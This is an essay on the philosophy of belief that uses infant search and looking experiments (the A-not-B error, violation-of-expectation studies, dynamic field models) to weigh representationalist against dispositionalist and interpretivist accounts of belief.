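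Infants also explore more after a surprising event. Perez and Feigenson (2022), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, argue that the infants are trying to explain the event and aren't just more excited. Neural evidence could help too, but Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, measured adults, whose responses can't show what 5-month-olds represent. *Amazed or Amused* (2026) points out that infants also smile and laugh at odd but possible things that people do with objects, so the meaning of an infant's attention may depend on the social setting as well as the physical event.

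In *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, Markus Paulus (2022) says that researchers should abandon the method. He ranks ways of measuring infants' looking by how much a researcher has to assume. If a newborn looks longer at her mother's face than at a stranger's, the researcher can conclude fairly directly that the newborn distinguishes them. A habituation experiment adds assumptions about memory, and a violation-of-expectation experiment adds more about which features infants notice, which they find familiar, and why they look longer. Paulus argues that there are too many such features for control groups to rule out every alternative explanation.

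Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend the method as an important tool for studying infants. Margoni and colleagues agree with Paulus that longer looking can have causes other than an expectation, and say researchers should routinely test for these other causes. They think good control conditions can do this, and they find the lower-level explanations proposed for particular findings unconvincing.

Paulus's objection is stronger for some experiments than for others. One of his examples is a 2005 experiment on whether 15-month-olds understand that someone else can have a false belief. Infants had to follow what an actor in a visor could see while boxes and a toy slice of watermelon moved by themselves. The screen experiment, in which a screen turns in front of a box, gives infants far less to notice. The objection also doesn't justify rejecting all the results together. A familiarity preference might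 explain the screen experiment, but it would not explain why a hint about a second rabbit removes infants' preference. The screen experiment alone is weak evidence, but the wider set of results makes it fairly likely that infants represent some hidden objects before they can search for them reliably.

### When infants search with their eyes

If infants know where the toy is and fail only because reaching is difficult, they should do better when they can answer by looking. In the looking version of the A-not-B task, the experimenter records where the infant looks instead of where she reaches. Ramos and colleagues report that the findings are mixed. Hofstadter and Reznick (1996) and Diamond found that infants did better when looking, Matthews and colleagues found similar results in both versions, and Bell and Adams found that the comparison depended on the type of error.

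Infants can also make the error with their eyes. In a study by Martha Ann Bell, tabulated by Ramos and colleagues, 8-month-olds did the looking version with no delay. A group with poor working memory looked at the correct place on 38% of trials before the switch and 7% after it. These figures describe only the weaker group, so they aren't typical for the age, but they show that difficulty with reaching can't be the whole explanation.

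These results are compatible with Baillargeon and Graber's because the infants were doing different things. In the looking version of the search task, the infant has to choose where to look, and her eyes can return to A out of habit just as her hand can. In the violation-of-expectation version, she sees the toy come out and only has to notice that something is wrong. She might do that with a weaker memory of the toy's location than she would need to resist returning to A and look or reach towards B instead.

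## Belief as stored representation and belief as disposition

An infant's reaches and looks can suggest different beliefs about where the toy is, and whether to trust the reaches or the looks depends on what a belief is. Philosophers have mostly debated that question using examples of adults who believe everyday facts, and their favourite is the belief that there is beer in the fridge.

### Sentences, maps and magnets

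Jerry Fodor, probably the best-known representationalist, thought that believing something involves having a sentence in one's head. The sentence is in an inner "language of thought" that all humans share, rather than in English or any other spoken language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with a spreadsheet. When someone types 4 into cell A1, the computer produces a sentence in machine language that means "value 4 in cell A1". If a rule makes column B twice column A, the computer produces another sentence that means "value 8 in cell B1". Fodor thought that people reason in broadly the same way, by forming new sentences from old ones according to rules.

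To believe that there is beer in the fridge, a person must have the sentence in the right causal role, since someone who merely hopes that there is beer in the fridge would have the same sentence.

Fodor's view combines three claims of increasing strength:

1. Some internal state carries the content of the belief.
2. Each belief has an internal state of its own.
3. That state is built up like a sentence, from parts that work like words.

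One can accept the weakest claim and reject the other two. Suppose Cynthia keeps track of her kitchen with something like a mental map. The map carries the information that the beer is in the fridge and that the fridge is near the table, but it does not contain a separate state for each belief, and no part of it works like the word "near".

Fred Dretske defended a representationalism that doesn't require sentences either. He held that an internal state represents what it has the function of tracking. Some marine bacteria, for example, contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this leads the bacteria downwards, away from surface water that is toxic to them. On Dretske's account the magnets represent the direction of safer water, but the bacteria have no beliefs. He thought belief requires many such systems working together to guide behaviour,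 some of them acquired by learning. Exactly how complex the whole must be was, he thought, a question about how to use the word "belief".

*Belief and Cognitive Science* (Moore, 2021) also defends representationalism without assuming that all believers store information in the same format. Moore imagines a dog and a person who both go to the kitchen because they smell frying sausages. Both seem to believe there is food there, although the person can infer far more from this than the dog can.

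Critics usually target a stronger form of representationalism. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), the dispositionalist Eric Schwitzgebel attacks what he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism. On this view, a representation of what a person believes is normally either present in her mind or absent from it, with nothing in between, and she acts because she has retrieved particular representations rather than closely related ones. If Schwitzgebel is right that minds do not work this way, that is a problem for Fodor's view but may not be one for Dretske's.

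### The case for stored beliefs

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, argue that only representations can explain how beliefs cause things. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Beliefs cause actions, and they cause other beliefs when people reason.
2. A disposition causes nothing by itself. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it.
3. If beliefs are dispositions, then, whatever underlies the disposition must do the causal work. This must be either a state of the brain or a psychological state.
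4. It can't be a state of the brain, because no one kind of brain state goes with each belief.
5. The only plausible psychological states are mental representations.

They conclude that a dispositionalist who wants beliefs to cause anything has to rely on representations after all.

Dispositions and representations differ less sharply than this argument suggests, because a stored representation does nothing by itself either. Cynthia may have the sentence about the beer in her memory all day but stay on the couch until she gets thirsty and recalls that sentence. McKitrick (2005), in *Are dispositions causally relevant?*, also argues that dispositions are causally relevant on the most plausible accounts of causal relevance.

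It is also unclear why a belief should need a single kind of brain state. Just as a glass and a biscuit can both be fragile for different physical reasons, different brain states could underlie the same belief in different people and lead each of them to go to the fridge.

A dispositionalist can accept that representations cause everything we attribute to beliefs and still deny that believing something consists in having a representation. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that we should take belief to be whatever appears in the best explanations of how beliefs behave. This principle is reasonable, but their argument then depends on whether those explanations require representations.

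One reason to think that beliefs are stored representations is that thought is systematic. Someone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can normally also think that the mouse sees the tiger. Fodor argued that this would be a strange coincidence unless the two thoughts had the same parts in a different arrangement. Thought is also productive: people can think indefinitely many new things, and reusable parts would explain this too. It is harder to explain these features if beliefs are dispositions, because it is hard to say what the parts of a disposition would be.

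These facts are good evidence that some mental representations have structure, but they do not show that the structure is like language's. A map that can show the river north of the mountain can also show the mountain north of the river. Maps are also easier to update, because moving the mountain changes its distance from everything else at once, whereas someone who stored the distances in sentences would have to change them one by one. But sentences make it easier to understand how a person can have inconsistent beliefs, or believe that there are some lakes east of the mountain without any idea how many.

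Systematicity also concerns what people can think, whether or not they believe it. A dispositionalist could say that structured representations give Cynthia the ability to think about beer and fridges, while her belief that there is beer in the fridge consists in how she is disposed to act, feel and reason.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum therefore also use experiments that concern belief more directly. In one, people who had to pick out the spades and clubs from a set of playing cards were faster and made fewer errors than people who had to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. Both groups had to pick out the same cards, so the difference must come from how they thought of the task. A representationalist can say that one group's belief about the task contained "not" and the other's didn't. The group with "not" had to do an extra step for each card.

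The second group's slowness would remain unexplained if a dispositionalist said only that the group was disposed to sort slowly. The experiment is fairly strong evidence that people sometimes use representations with a sentence-like structure. But the participants had just received their instructions in words and were holding them in mind as they sorted. Beliefs that someone has had for years and never put into words may take a different form.

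Another of their examples is a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. Participants did an extremely dull task, turning knobs, and the experimenters then asked them to tell other people that it had been fun. Those who were paid $1 to lie later said they had enjoyed the task more than those who were paid $20 did. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but people who had lied for $1 had evidence that they were bad, which conflicted with their belief that they were good. They resolved this uncomfortable conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun.

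This suggests that beliefs affect one another in ways people don't notice. But it doesn't show that each belief has a state of its own, and a dispositionalist can count a tendency to feel uncomfortable about such conflicts as one of the dispositions that make up a belief.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite the "sleeper effect", in which a claim that people rejected because it came from a bad source becomes more convincing to them over time. They ask how a disposition could grow stronger when nothing has exercised it. This is less puzzling than they suggest, since a rubber band can become more brittle in a drawer without anyone stretching it. The better question is what changes inside the person during that time. A representationalist can at least answer that the claim has lost its link to its source in the person's memory.

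### Patterns of acting, feeling and thinking

Gilbert Ryle gave dispositionalism its classic statement in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In one of his examples, a skater believes that the ice is dangerously thin. She readily says that it is thin and objects when others deny it, but she also skates warily, shudders, imagines accidents and warns other people. Ryle thought that holding this belief was a matter of being prone to do all these things.

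There are two standard objections to dispositional accounts of belief. First, people with the same belief may act differently if they want different things. Someone who enjoys getting wet won't take an umbrella when she thinks it will rain. Second, some beliefs hardly show in behaviour. For example, a Muscovite in 1937 who believed Stalin's purges were wrong would have had good reason to hide it.

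In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) tries to meet these objections by including phenomenal and cognitive dispositions in his account of belief, as well as behavioural ones. If Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge, his behavioural dispositions include going to the fridge when he wants a beer. His phenomenal dispositions, which concern conscious experience, include feeling surprised if he finds none there. His cognitive dispositions include concluding that there is beer in the house.

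These dispositions belong to what Schwitzgebel calls a dispositional stereotype, the cluster that people associate with a particular belief. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. The more of them Joe has, and the more central they are, the more accurate it is to say that he believes there is beer in the fridge. How closely someone must match the stereotype depends partly on why we are asking. A child may remember that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 while being unsure whether they were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. Someone predicting her score in a quiz on dates can say that she believes they landed there in 1620, but in other contexts this would be misleading.

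Joe may also fail to act on a disposition without this counting against his belief. If he is stingy, he won't offer his beer to a thirsty guest, and may even deny having any. Schwitzgebel excuses this because Joe's other dispositions are still there, so he will go to the fridge as usual once the guest has left. The excuse would be much less convincing if Joe also failed to look there when he was alone and wanted a beer. Schwitzgebel admits that no exact rule separates good excuses from bad ones, but points out that scientists also rely on generalisations with exceptions nobody can list in full.

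This answers the Muscovite objection quite well, since a man who hides his opinion still feels and reasons like someone who has it. Answering the umbrella objection requires a larger concession, that a description of one belief can mention the person's other beliefs and desires. Schwitzgebel accepts this because he isn't trying to define belief in non-mental terms. His account therefore gives conditions for saying that someone has a particular belief, but it doesn't explain how a physical system comes to have any beliefs, which Fodor and Dretske were also trying to explain.

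A major argument for dispositionalism is that people ascribe beliefs successfully without knowing what goes on inside anyone's head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who becomes an American tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic activist, and behaves just as a human in his position would. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, although we have no idea what is inside him. If he turned out to have no inner sentences, it would be odd to conclude that he had never believed anything about football.

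A representationalist can reply that people often recognise a thing long before they know what makes it that thing. We can tell cats by how they look and act, but an animal that looked and acted just like a cat might not be one if it had different DNA and a different evolutionary history. In the same way, Rudolfo might only seem to have beliefs, so our confidence that he has them doesn't settle the question. But biologists have a good reason to care about the ancestry of cats, and the representationalist needs a comparable reason to care whether Rudolfo has sentences in his head, since he will do our taxes equally well with or without them.

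### Belief as the best interpretation

Interpretivists would also credit Rudolfo with beliefs. The best-known of them, Daniel Dennett, started from how we predict what others will do. We assume that a person is reasonably rational, work out what she ought to believe and want in her situation, and expect her to act accordingly. Dennett called this taking the "intentional stance". He held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail this way is a believer.

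A dispositionalist compares a person with the stereotype for one belief at a time, while an interpretivist looks for the whole set of beliefs and desires that makes the most sense of the person's behavior. They usually agree, but they can differ over someone who acts strangely, because an interpretivist has a reason to prefer beliefs that make that person look rational. This difference is one of degree, since Schwitzgebel thinks the stereotypes partly reflect how people ought to think.

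Critics worry that interpretivism implies that too many things have beliefs. We can predict what a thermostat will do by saying that it believes the room is too cold and wants to warm it. Dennett accepted that the difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree, which many philosophers find hard to believe. There may also be two equally good interpretations of the same person, in which case an interpretivist has to say that nothing further settles what that person believes.

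*Lack of Attitude* (2026) makes the related proposal that ascriptions of belief are useful, idealised models of a person's unconscious dispositions. On this view, beliefs are neither dispositions nor representations, much as the average family in an economic model isn't a particular household.

### The queen and the zebras

In a 1978 essay on Fodor, Dennett described a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, thought it should get its queen out early. The description was accurate and useful, because the program did tend to do this and an opponent could take advantage of it. But the program contained no line or stored item that meant "get the queen out early". The tendency came from many parts of the program working together.

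Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a representationalist doesn't need to find such an item. The program never used a rule about the queen, so no thought about getting it out early caused a move. It did have to represent what it used in its calculations, such as the positions of the pieces.

Fodor's distinction is sensible, but it means denying that the program believed what the designer said it did. A dispositionalist might well deny this too, because apart from the way it played, the program had few of the dispositions one would expect. It couldn't have stated the rule, felt surprised by a counterexample or used the rule to advise another player. The case shows that ascribing a belief can be useful when nothing stored corresponds to it, but it is weaker evidence that such a belief exists.

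Some human beliefs raise the same problem more forcefully. Dennett guessed that his readers had never considered whether zebras in the wild wear overcoats. They would all have said that zebras don't, and would have been astonished to see one in a coat. They seem to have already believed that zebras don't wear overcoats, but it is implausible that each had stored a sentence about it.

Schwitzgebel shows in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* how quickly such beliefs multiply. Cynthia believes that there are a few beers in her fridge, so she presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end. Apart from this endless series, she has beliefs about other features of the beers, such as their location, price and brand. If there are nine such features with ten possible values each, this gives a billion closely related beliefs. Storing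 just 1% of them would require 10 million representations.

Representationalists usually respond by distinguishing core beliefs, which a person stores, from tacit beliefs, which she can quickly derive from them. If Cynthia has stored the information that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door, she can work out almost everything else she believes about the bottles when she needs to. In effect, representationalists give up the claim that each belief has its own state but keep the weaker claim that some state carries the content.

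The distinction needs a limit, however, because we do not already believe everything we can quickly derive. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, since 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, but most people do not believe it until they have added the digits.

A dispositionalist can explain the difference between 112 and the zebras. Before doing the sum, a person would not be surprised to hear that three children had shared 112 sweets equally, but she would be surprised by a zebra in an overcoat. In many cases in between, she would hesitate briefly or feel mildly surprised. A dispositionalist expects such cases, while a representationalist has to decide how quickly something must be derivable to count as a belief, or else count only what is stored.

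Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take the stricter option, that a person literally believes only what she has stored. They say experiments can help show what that is. Someone who has stored the fact that there are eight planets should confirm it faster than the claim that there are fewer than 127, which she has to infer. They acknowledge that speed alone isn't decisive, since a person may take longer to retrieve an old password than to work out that there are more atoms in the universe than presidents named Bush.

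Schwitzgebel doubts that such tests could tell whether Cynthia has stored "beer in the fridge" or "Lucky Lager in the fridge". Her response time also depends on how long she takes to understand the question, and on much else. He seems right that the difference would be hard to test, but it could still be real. A more serious problem with the strict option is that it makes most of what we ordinarily say about belief false. If Cynthia has stored only a fact about Lucky Lager, the strict option implies that she doesn't believe there is beer in the fridge, even when she is walking over to get one.

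In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), Schwitzgebel raises a similar difficulty about what makes her get up. A representationalist who thinks that specific stored beliefs cause specific actions must say that a particular representation caused this one, perhaps one about beer in the fridge, Lucky Lager in the door, or something cheap in the usual place. Schwitzgebel thinks the question need not have an exact answer, just as there need not be a single sentence that states the cause of the First World War.

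A representationalist could answer that a single detailed mental map of the kitchen caused Cynthia's action, and that all these descriptions fit that map. This is plausible, but it again gives up the claim that separate beliefs are separate states. Cynthia also can't attend to the whole map at once, so she would have to pick out the part that matters, and we would again have to ask which part caused her to act.

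### When words and habits conflict

Moore (2023) writes in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that Schwitzgebel's main argument for his account is that it makes better sense of people who seem partly to believe something and partly not to. Schwitzgebel gives the example of Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to her husband, and she criticises a friend whose daughter uses drugs. But she is afraid when her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in certain moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes.

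Geraldine is confident in some situations that he smokes and in others that he doesn't, so it would be wrong to say that she is 60% sure. Schwitzgebel says that she is in between believing that he smokes and not believing it, and that once we have described how she acts, feels and thinks in all these situations, there is nothing more to find out about what she "really" believes. An interpretivist could say much the same if no single set of beliefs makes good sense of everything she does.

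Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say instead that Geraldine believes both things. They think people store beliefs in separate fragments and use different fragments in different situations. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that it was parallel to a railway, and that the railway ran east–west. These can't all be true, but he didn't notice until he considered them together. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add that the conflict between Geraldine's beliefs makes her uncomfortable, and that she relieves the discomfort by being hard on her friend.

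This is an attempt to explain her behaviour, and it predicts something about when she will be harsh. But a theorist can invent a new fragment every time someone is inconsistent. To avoid this, the theorist needs independent evidence of where one fragment ends and another begins, such as evidence that the same cues bring a whole group of beliefs into use together.

Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, reports Mandelbaum's view that someone who hears "dogs are made of paper" will believe it, even after rejecting it as absurd, because the sentence enters her memory and starts to influence her thinking. On this view, she also believes at the same time that dogs are not made of paper. Schwitzgebel would rather say that she may have both representations but believes only that dogs are not made of paper.

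Forgetting divides the two sides in a similar way. Schwitzgebel used to know the surname of his college roommate's best friend. Over the years he went from recalling it easily to merely recognising it, and finally forgot it altogether. He argues that the belief faded gradually, with no exact moment when it disappeared. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would say that the name may have stayed in his memory for most of that time while becoming harder to retrieve. Their explanation is more informative than simply calling the case in-between, because tests of recall and recognition can show how accessible a memory is. But Schwitzgebel can accept that the name was still in memory and say that a person who can no longer use it in most situations only partly has the belief.

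Failures of access support the weakest representational claim. Someone reads an email saying that a bridge is closed, drives towards the bridge anyway, and remembers the email as she arrives. She received no new message, so something in her must have kept the information while she drove.

### Does a disposition explain anything?

It sounds empty to say that Cynthia went to the fridge because she was disposed to go there when she wanted a beer. It is like saying that a pill makes people sleepy because it has the power to cause sleep. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that dispositionalism has this weakness in general. They accept that dispositions can help us predict behavior. If we know that someone is conscientious, we can expect her not to leave dirty dishes in the sink. But her conscientiousness isn't part of the mechanism that moves her hands when she washes the dishes.

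The charge of emptiness is too strong, because a belief is a much wider pattern than the action it explains. When we say that Cynthia went to the kitchen because she believed there was beer in the fridge, we rule out that she went to feed the cat, and we can predict that she will be disappointed if she finds none. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right that this explanation doesn't tell us how the pattern comes about.

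Schwitzgebel replies that believing something need not consist in having a stored representation. Some internal structures explain why extraverts are talkative and seek company, but nobody thinks that being an extravert consists in having an inner switch set to "E". Psychologists can study those structures without defining extraversion by a guess about them. He says the same of belief, and adds that the evidence for a stored representation behind every belief is poor.

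The comparison works only if the structures behind belief are as varied as those behind extraversion. If cognitive scientists found that one kind of stored state explained nearly everything we associate with belief, it would be reasonable to identify belief with that state, just as chemists were right to identify water with H₂O. Neither side can yet show how varied these structures are.

Representationalists sometimes appeal to common sense. We say that people act because of what they believe, which seems to treat beliefs as things inside them that produce their actions. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, traces this reading to a 1963 paper by the philosopher Donald Davidson and argues that no good evidence supports it. Psychologists who study how people ascribe beliefs often cite Davidson, Curry says, but their experiments do not show that ordinary people think of beliefs as inner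 causes. Fodor stipulated that they do, because he found the idea intuitively plausible.

Curry's argument relies on a distinction between two kinds of cause. One event can produce another, as a billiard ball moves the next by hitting it. Or one event can depend on another, in that it would not have happened without it. In Curry's example, a niece freely confesses to her mother that she has done something wrong. We might explain this by saying that she believes her mother loves her unconditionally. This implies that she wouldn't have confessed so freely without the belief, but it doesn't have to mean that the belief is a part of her mind that set off the confession. The explanation places the confession in a wider pattern, in which she feels safe with her mother and tells her about everything important.

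If Curry is right, the premise that beliefs cause actions gives Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum less support than it seems to, because a dispositionalist can accept it as the claim that actions depend on beliefs. A dispositionalist may be able to treat reasoning the same way. Someone who concludes that X is striped because she believes that X is a tiger and that tigers are striped would not have reached that conclusion without those beliefs.

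But Curry is writing about how people think of beliefs when they explain one another's behaviour, and he allows that Fodor may be right about how minds work. The niece's aunt or uncle may be thinking only of a pattern, even if stored sentences in the niece's head produce everything she does. A representationalist would need evidence from cognitive science to show that they do, because common sense doesn't settle the question.

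In *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel says he would abandon dispositionalism if researchers could point to the structure that a person has when she believes that her daughter is at school. By 2022 he was suggesting a compromise, in which such a representation might be present whenever someone believes something, without being what the belief consists in. The discovery would then not force him to give up his view, and the two sides would disagree only about a creature like Rudolfo, who lacks the representation but behaves as if he had it.

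## What the infant evidence implies about belief

Rudolfo is imaginary, but real infants might also act as if they had a representation they lack. If the field model is right, infants can find a toy without representing it, which suggests that belief doesn't require representation. The looking experiments suggest instead that infants do represent the toy and therefore have a belief about it. Both arguments rely on steps that the experiments don't establish.

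### From correct reaching to knowledge

The argument from reaching goes as follows:

1. The field model produces correct reaches without representing the toy.
2. An infant who reliably reaches to the right place knows where the toy is.
3. So knowing where something is does not require representing it.

The argument so far supports a conclusion about belief only if we also assume that anyone who knows something believes it. Most philosophers accept this, but Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, suggests that knowledge does not require belief. Someone who agrees with him could accept the rest of the argument and still say that belief requires a representation.

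It is also doubtful that the model lacks representations. Its equations have no term for a toy, but a self-sustained peak at B does much of what a representation does. It forms because the experimenter hid something at B, and it guides the infant's reach afterward. It can also be wrong, since it would still send the infant's hand to B if someone secretly took the toy away during the delay.

It is less clear what the peak would represent. The field covers directions of reaching, and a waved lid can produce the same kind of peak as a hidden toy, so "reach over there" describes it at least as well as "the toy is over there". Turning the infant during the delay could separate these two interpretations, because a plan to move her hand to the right would now take it to the wrong place, while a record of the toy's location would not. The robot that Schöner describes defines its field over directions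 in the room and corrects for its own turns, so its peak stays with the place where the cue appeared. In the robot, at least, the peak is more like a record of a place than a plan for one movement.

A defender of the argument might prefer the example of a young infant who reaches to B at once. In the model, activation at B is already fading when she reaches, so she needs no lasting state that stands for the toy. But she may only be carrying on from what she has just seen, so it is hard to say that she knows where the toy is. We have better reason to credit an infant with knowledge when she reaches correctly after a delay, and the model needs a lasting peak of activation to produce that reach.

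Reliable success doesn't always indicate knowledge either, since the memory trace alone can produce the model's correct reaches on the later A trials.

A single possible case of knowledge without a representation would be enough to show that knowledge doesn't require one. The robot could be that case even if the model isn't true of infants, but we would have to agree that the robot knows where the cue was. Anyone who thinks that knowledge requires a representation will deny this or say that the peak is one. It is more plausible that infants know something, but to use them as the counterexample, we need evidence that the model describes what happens inside them. Their reaches don't provide much, since other models produce similar errors.

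Even a correct model of infants' reaching would explain only a small part of what we expect from someone who knows where a toy is. An older child who knows that her toy is under the left-hand lid can ask her brother to lift it, refuse to look in the garden, or work out that the dog hasn't taken the toy. The field model accounts for the direction of a single reach. It gives no reason to think that a child could do all these things without representing the toy.

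### From longer looking to belief

The argument from looking has a similar form:

1. Infants look longer when a toy hidden at B comes out of A, so they expected it to be at B.
2. The best explanation is that they had stored a representation of the toy at B.
3. So they believed that the toy was at B.

Even if infants do store something, it may be less than the argument needs. Meltzoff and Moore (1998), in *Object Representation, Identity, and the Paradox of Early Permanence*, distinguish between representing an object, understanding that it is the same object as before, and understanding that it continued to exist while out of sight. They propose that young infants' representations do persist after an object disappears from view, but that infants at first identify objects by their places and paths. An infant who did this might take the toy that comes out of A for a second toy. She could look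 longer because it is new to her, without having expected the first toy to turn up anywhere.

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) gives a more general reason to doubt that having a representation means having a belief. He argues that people have many internal states, which he calls subdoxastic, that carry information and help produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves.

One of his examples comes from experiments in which Béla Julesz showed each eye a pattern of random black and white dots. The patterns were identical except that a patch of dots in one had moved slightly sideways. People saw the patch in front of the other dots or behind them. Something in the visual system must have registered the sideways shift, but people were unaware of it and could not say why the patch looked nearer or further away.

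Stich thinks beliefs differ from such states in two ways. People can normally become aware of what they believe and report it, and they can combine a belief with almost any other belief to draw a conclusion. He illustrates the second difference with a rule of grammar. Suppose a woman believes that if English has a certain rule, the linguist Noam Chomsky is mistaken. If she also believes that English has the rule, she will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if the rule is only stored in the part of her mind that processes language, she will not draw this conclusion, even though she follows the rule whenever she speaks.

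A state can represent something without being a belief. On Stich's account, calling a state a representation of something means only that it resembles the corresponding belief in some interesting way, for example in what causes it. An infant's record of the toy at B might resemble the belief that the toy is at B in this way, since the hiding would cause both.

Infants can't report anything, so only Stich's second difference is of much use here. *Do infants have a theory of mind?* (Rakoczy, 2012) applies it to experiments on whether infants understand what other people believe. Rakoczy argues that looking is too isolated and involuntary to reveal a belief, because a belief should show up in different situations and guide what someone deliberately does. He has the same worry about any ability that appears in looking times long before it appears in action.

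Psychologists often explain this gap by saying that infants have the knowledge but can't yet use it. Rakoczy thinks this is a mistake if infants' difficulty in using it is severe enough, because guiding action is part of what makes a state a belief. He draws an analogy with nerve fibres. Suppose that pain in a healthy person consists in the firing of certain fibres. If someone removed those fibres and made them fire in a test tube, there would be no pain, because the fibres would no longer be connected to the rest of the body. Similarly, a state that is a belief in an adult might not be one in an infant who lacks the right connections.

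### How isolated is the infant's record?

Some evidence suggests that what infants show by looking stays isolated for a long time. *Predicting the outcomes of physical events* (Hood, 2018) describes experiments in which two-year-olds failed to show knowledge of solidity and support. Yet infants of two and a half months look differently at possible and impossible events in which an object travels horizontally. The two-year-olds were old enough to solve search tasks in which an object moves out of sight, so a general inability to search for hidden things is unlikely to explain their failure. But noticing an odd outcome is easier than predicting an outcome, so they may have had the relevant information in a form too weak for prediction.

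Butterfill (2023), in *Inferential Isolation Is a Barrier to Understanding Cognitive Development*, treats isolation as a basic feature of the fast processes by which infants and adults track objects. He points out that verbal judgements do not reflect the results of these processes, and that cultural learning does not affect the processes. He therefore rejects Elizabeth Spelke's claim that they give rise to our concepts and beliefs. Spelke can partly agree with him, since he quotes her as saying that conscious minds have no access to the representations involved. But the results of the processes could still reach the rest of the mind even if their inner workings do not. People who view Julesz's random-dot stereograms, for example, know that a patch looks nearer without knowing that its position is shifted between the two eyes' images.

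A record of the toy's location could be such a result, so we need to ask whether infants can use it for anything besides looking. Butterfill defines two states as integrated if inference and practical reasoning can bring them roughly into line, and if they eventually come into line unless something such as distraction or time pressure prevents it. An infant's reaches and looks conflict after a delay, so we should test whether they agree once we remove such obstacles.

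Infants search at B when they can reach at once, when an adult has stood them up, or when their arms feel heavier than they did on the A trials. Standing up and wrist weights give an infant no information about where the toy is, so she must already have had some information about B that could guide her hand. A stored rule of grammar, one of Stich's examples, does not become available for thinking about Chomsky when someone changes position. These results are a good reason to doubt that the infant's information is as isolated as the information in Stich's examples.

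These findings don't prove that the infant's record of the object's location is a belief, because separate records may guide her looking and her reaching. In the field model, for example, leftover activation in a field for reaching guides her hand, and it need not be related to how long she looks. Stich also allows for states that are not beliefs themselves and produce beliefs only in the right circumstances. He cites an experiment in which men found a photograph of a woman more attractive when her pupils had been enlarged, though they couldn't say what had changed. Some of the men might have noticed the difference if asked about the pupils. Stich would say that a state that was not a belief had then helped them form a new belief. An infant who stands up might likewise form a belief that she did not have while sitting.

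Rakoczy adds a third difference, that beliefs involve concepts, which a thinker can freely recombine. If an infant can think that the toy is at B and that the cup is at A, she should also be able to think that the cup is at B. Infants do fairly well by this standard in experiments with boxes, toys and lids in many places. But these results alone don't show that infants can combine the idea of a toy with everything else they think about.

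*Belief* may also be the wrong word for what causes infants to look longer. *Phenomenal Expectations and the Developmental Origins of Knowledge of Objects* proposes that young infants track hidden objects using "phenomenal expectations", which concern how things are experienced. An adult watching a magician may have a similar expectation. She knows he is going to make a coin vanish, but she still feels that it must be in his closed hand and is startled when he opens his hand and it is empty, so her surprise would be a poor guide to what she believed.

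### One infant, four responses

To see what the theories of belief imply, it helps to imagine a nine-month-old, Mia, who responds in four ways on B trials:

- If she can reach at once, she reaches to B.
- After three seconds, she reaches to A.
- If she can only look, she looks towards B after the same delay.
- When an experimenter takes the toy out of A, she looks longer than when it comes out of B.

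Mia is a composite of findings from different infants of slightly different ages. Her behaviour is also more clear-cut than that of most real infants. Some infants look towards A as well as reaching there, and nine-month-olds with dull lids often go back to A without any delay. Her case can therefore show how the theories differ, but it isn't evidence for any of them.

A representationalist will ask what Mia has stored and how she uses it. If a single record of the toy at B produces all her correct responses, then she probably believes that the toy is at B, and after three seconds her reach follows habit, much as Diamond's caller dials the old number. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say instead that she has two conflicting beliefs, each in a separate fragment, and that her reach draws on the belief that the toy is at A. They would need evidence that she represents the toy at A, since a memory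 of past reaches does not represent where the toy is now. If the record that guides her looking affects nothing else, Stich's distinction suggests that it is not a belief.

Seeing what Mia does when she finds A empty would help us choose between these answers, because a record that affects only how long she looks shouldn't lead her to B even then. The representationalist therefore can't reach a verdict on Mia until we know more about her, but believes there is a definite answer to find.

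The dispositionalist needs little more evidence, because she only has to compare Mia with the stereotype for believing that the toy is at B. Mia partly fits it, since she looks at B, reaches there at once, and perhaps feels surprised when the toy comes out of A. But she also reaches to A when she wants the toy and nobody is holding her back.

How much this reach counts against the belief depends on whether habit excuses it. Joe's stinginess excuses him for not offering his guest a beer, because he still goes to the fridge when he wants one himself. Mia's failure is more central, since a belief about the toy's location would mainly help her get the toy. But we readily excuse an adult who dials an old number, because she can correct herself and tell us the new one. Mia can do less to show that she knew better, so her excuse is weaker.

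The natural conclusion is that Mia, like Geraldine, is in an in-between state. *In Between* (Schwitzgebel, 2001) argues that such states are common and that neither representationalism nor a theory of degrees of confidence can adequately explain them. Mia's behaviour supports the claim about confidence. An infant who was 55% sure that the toy was at B might hesitate or choose at random. She would have no reason to go firmly to B at once and firmly to A three seconds later unless her confidence had changed, and then where she looked should have changed too.

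His objection to representationalism is less convincing here. A peak of activation can be high, low or almost gone, so a representation can be partly present. A representationalist who doesn't think beliefs are mental sentences that are either present or absent could say that Mia half believes the toy is at B because she has half lost her record of its location.

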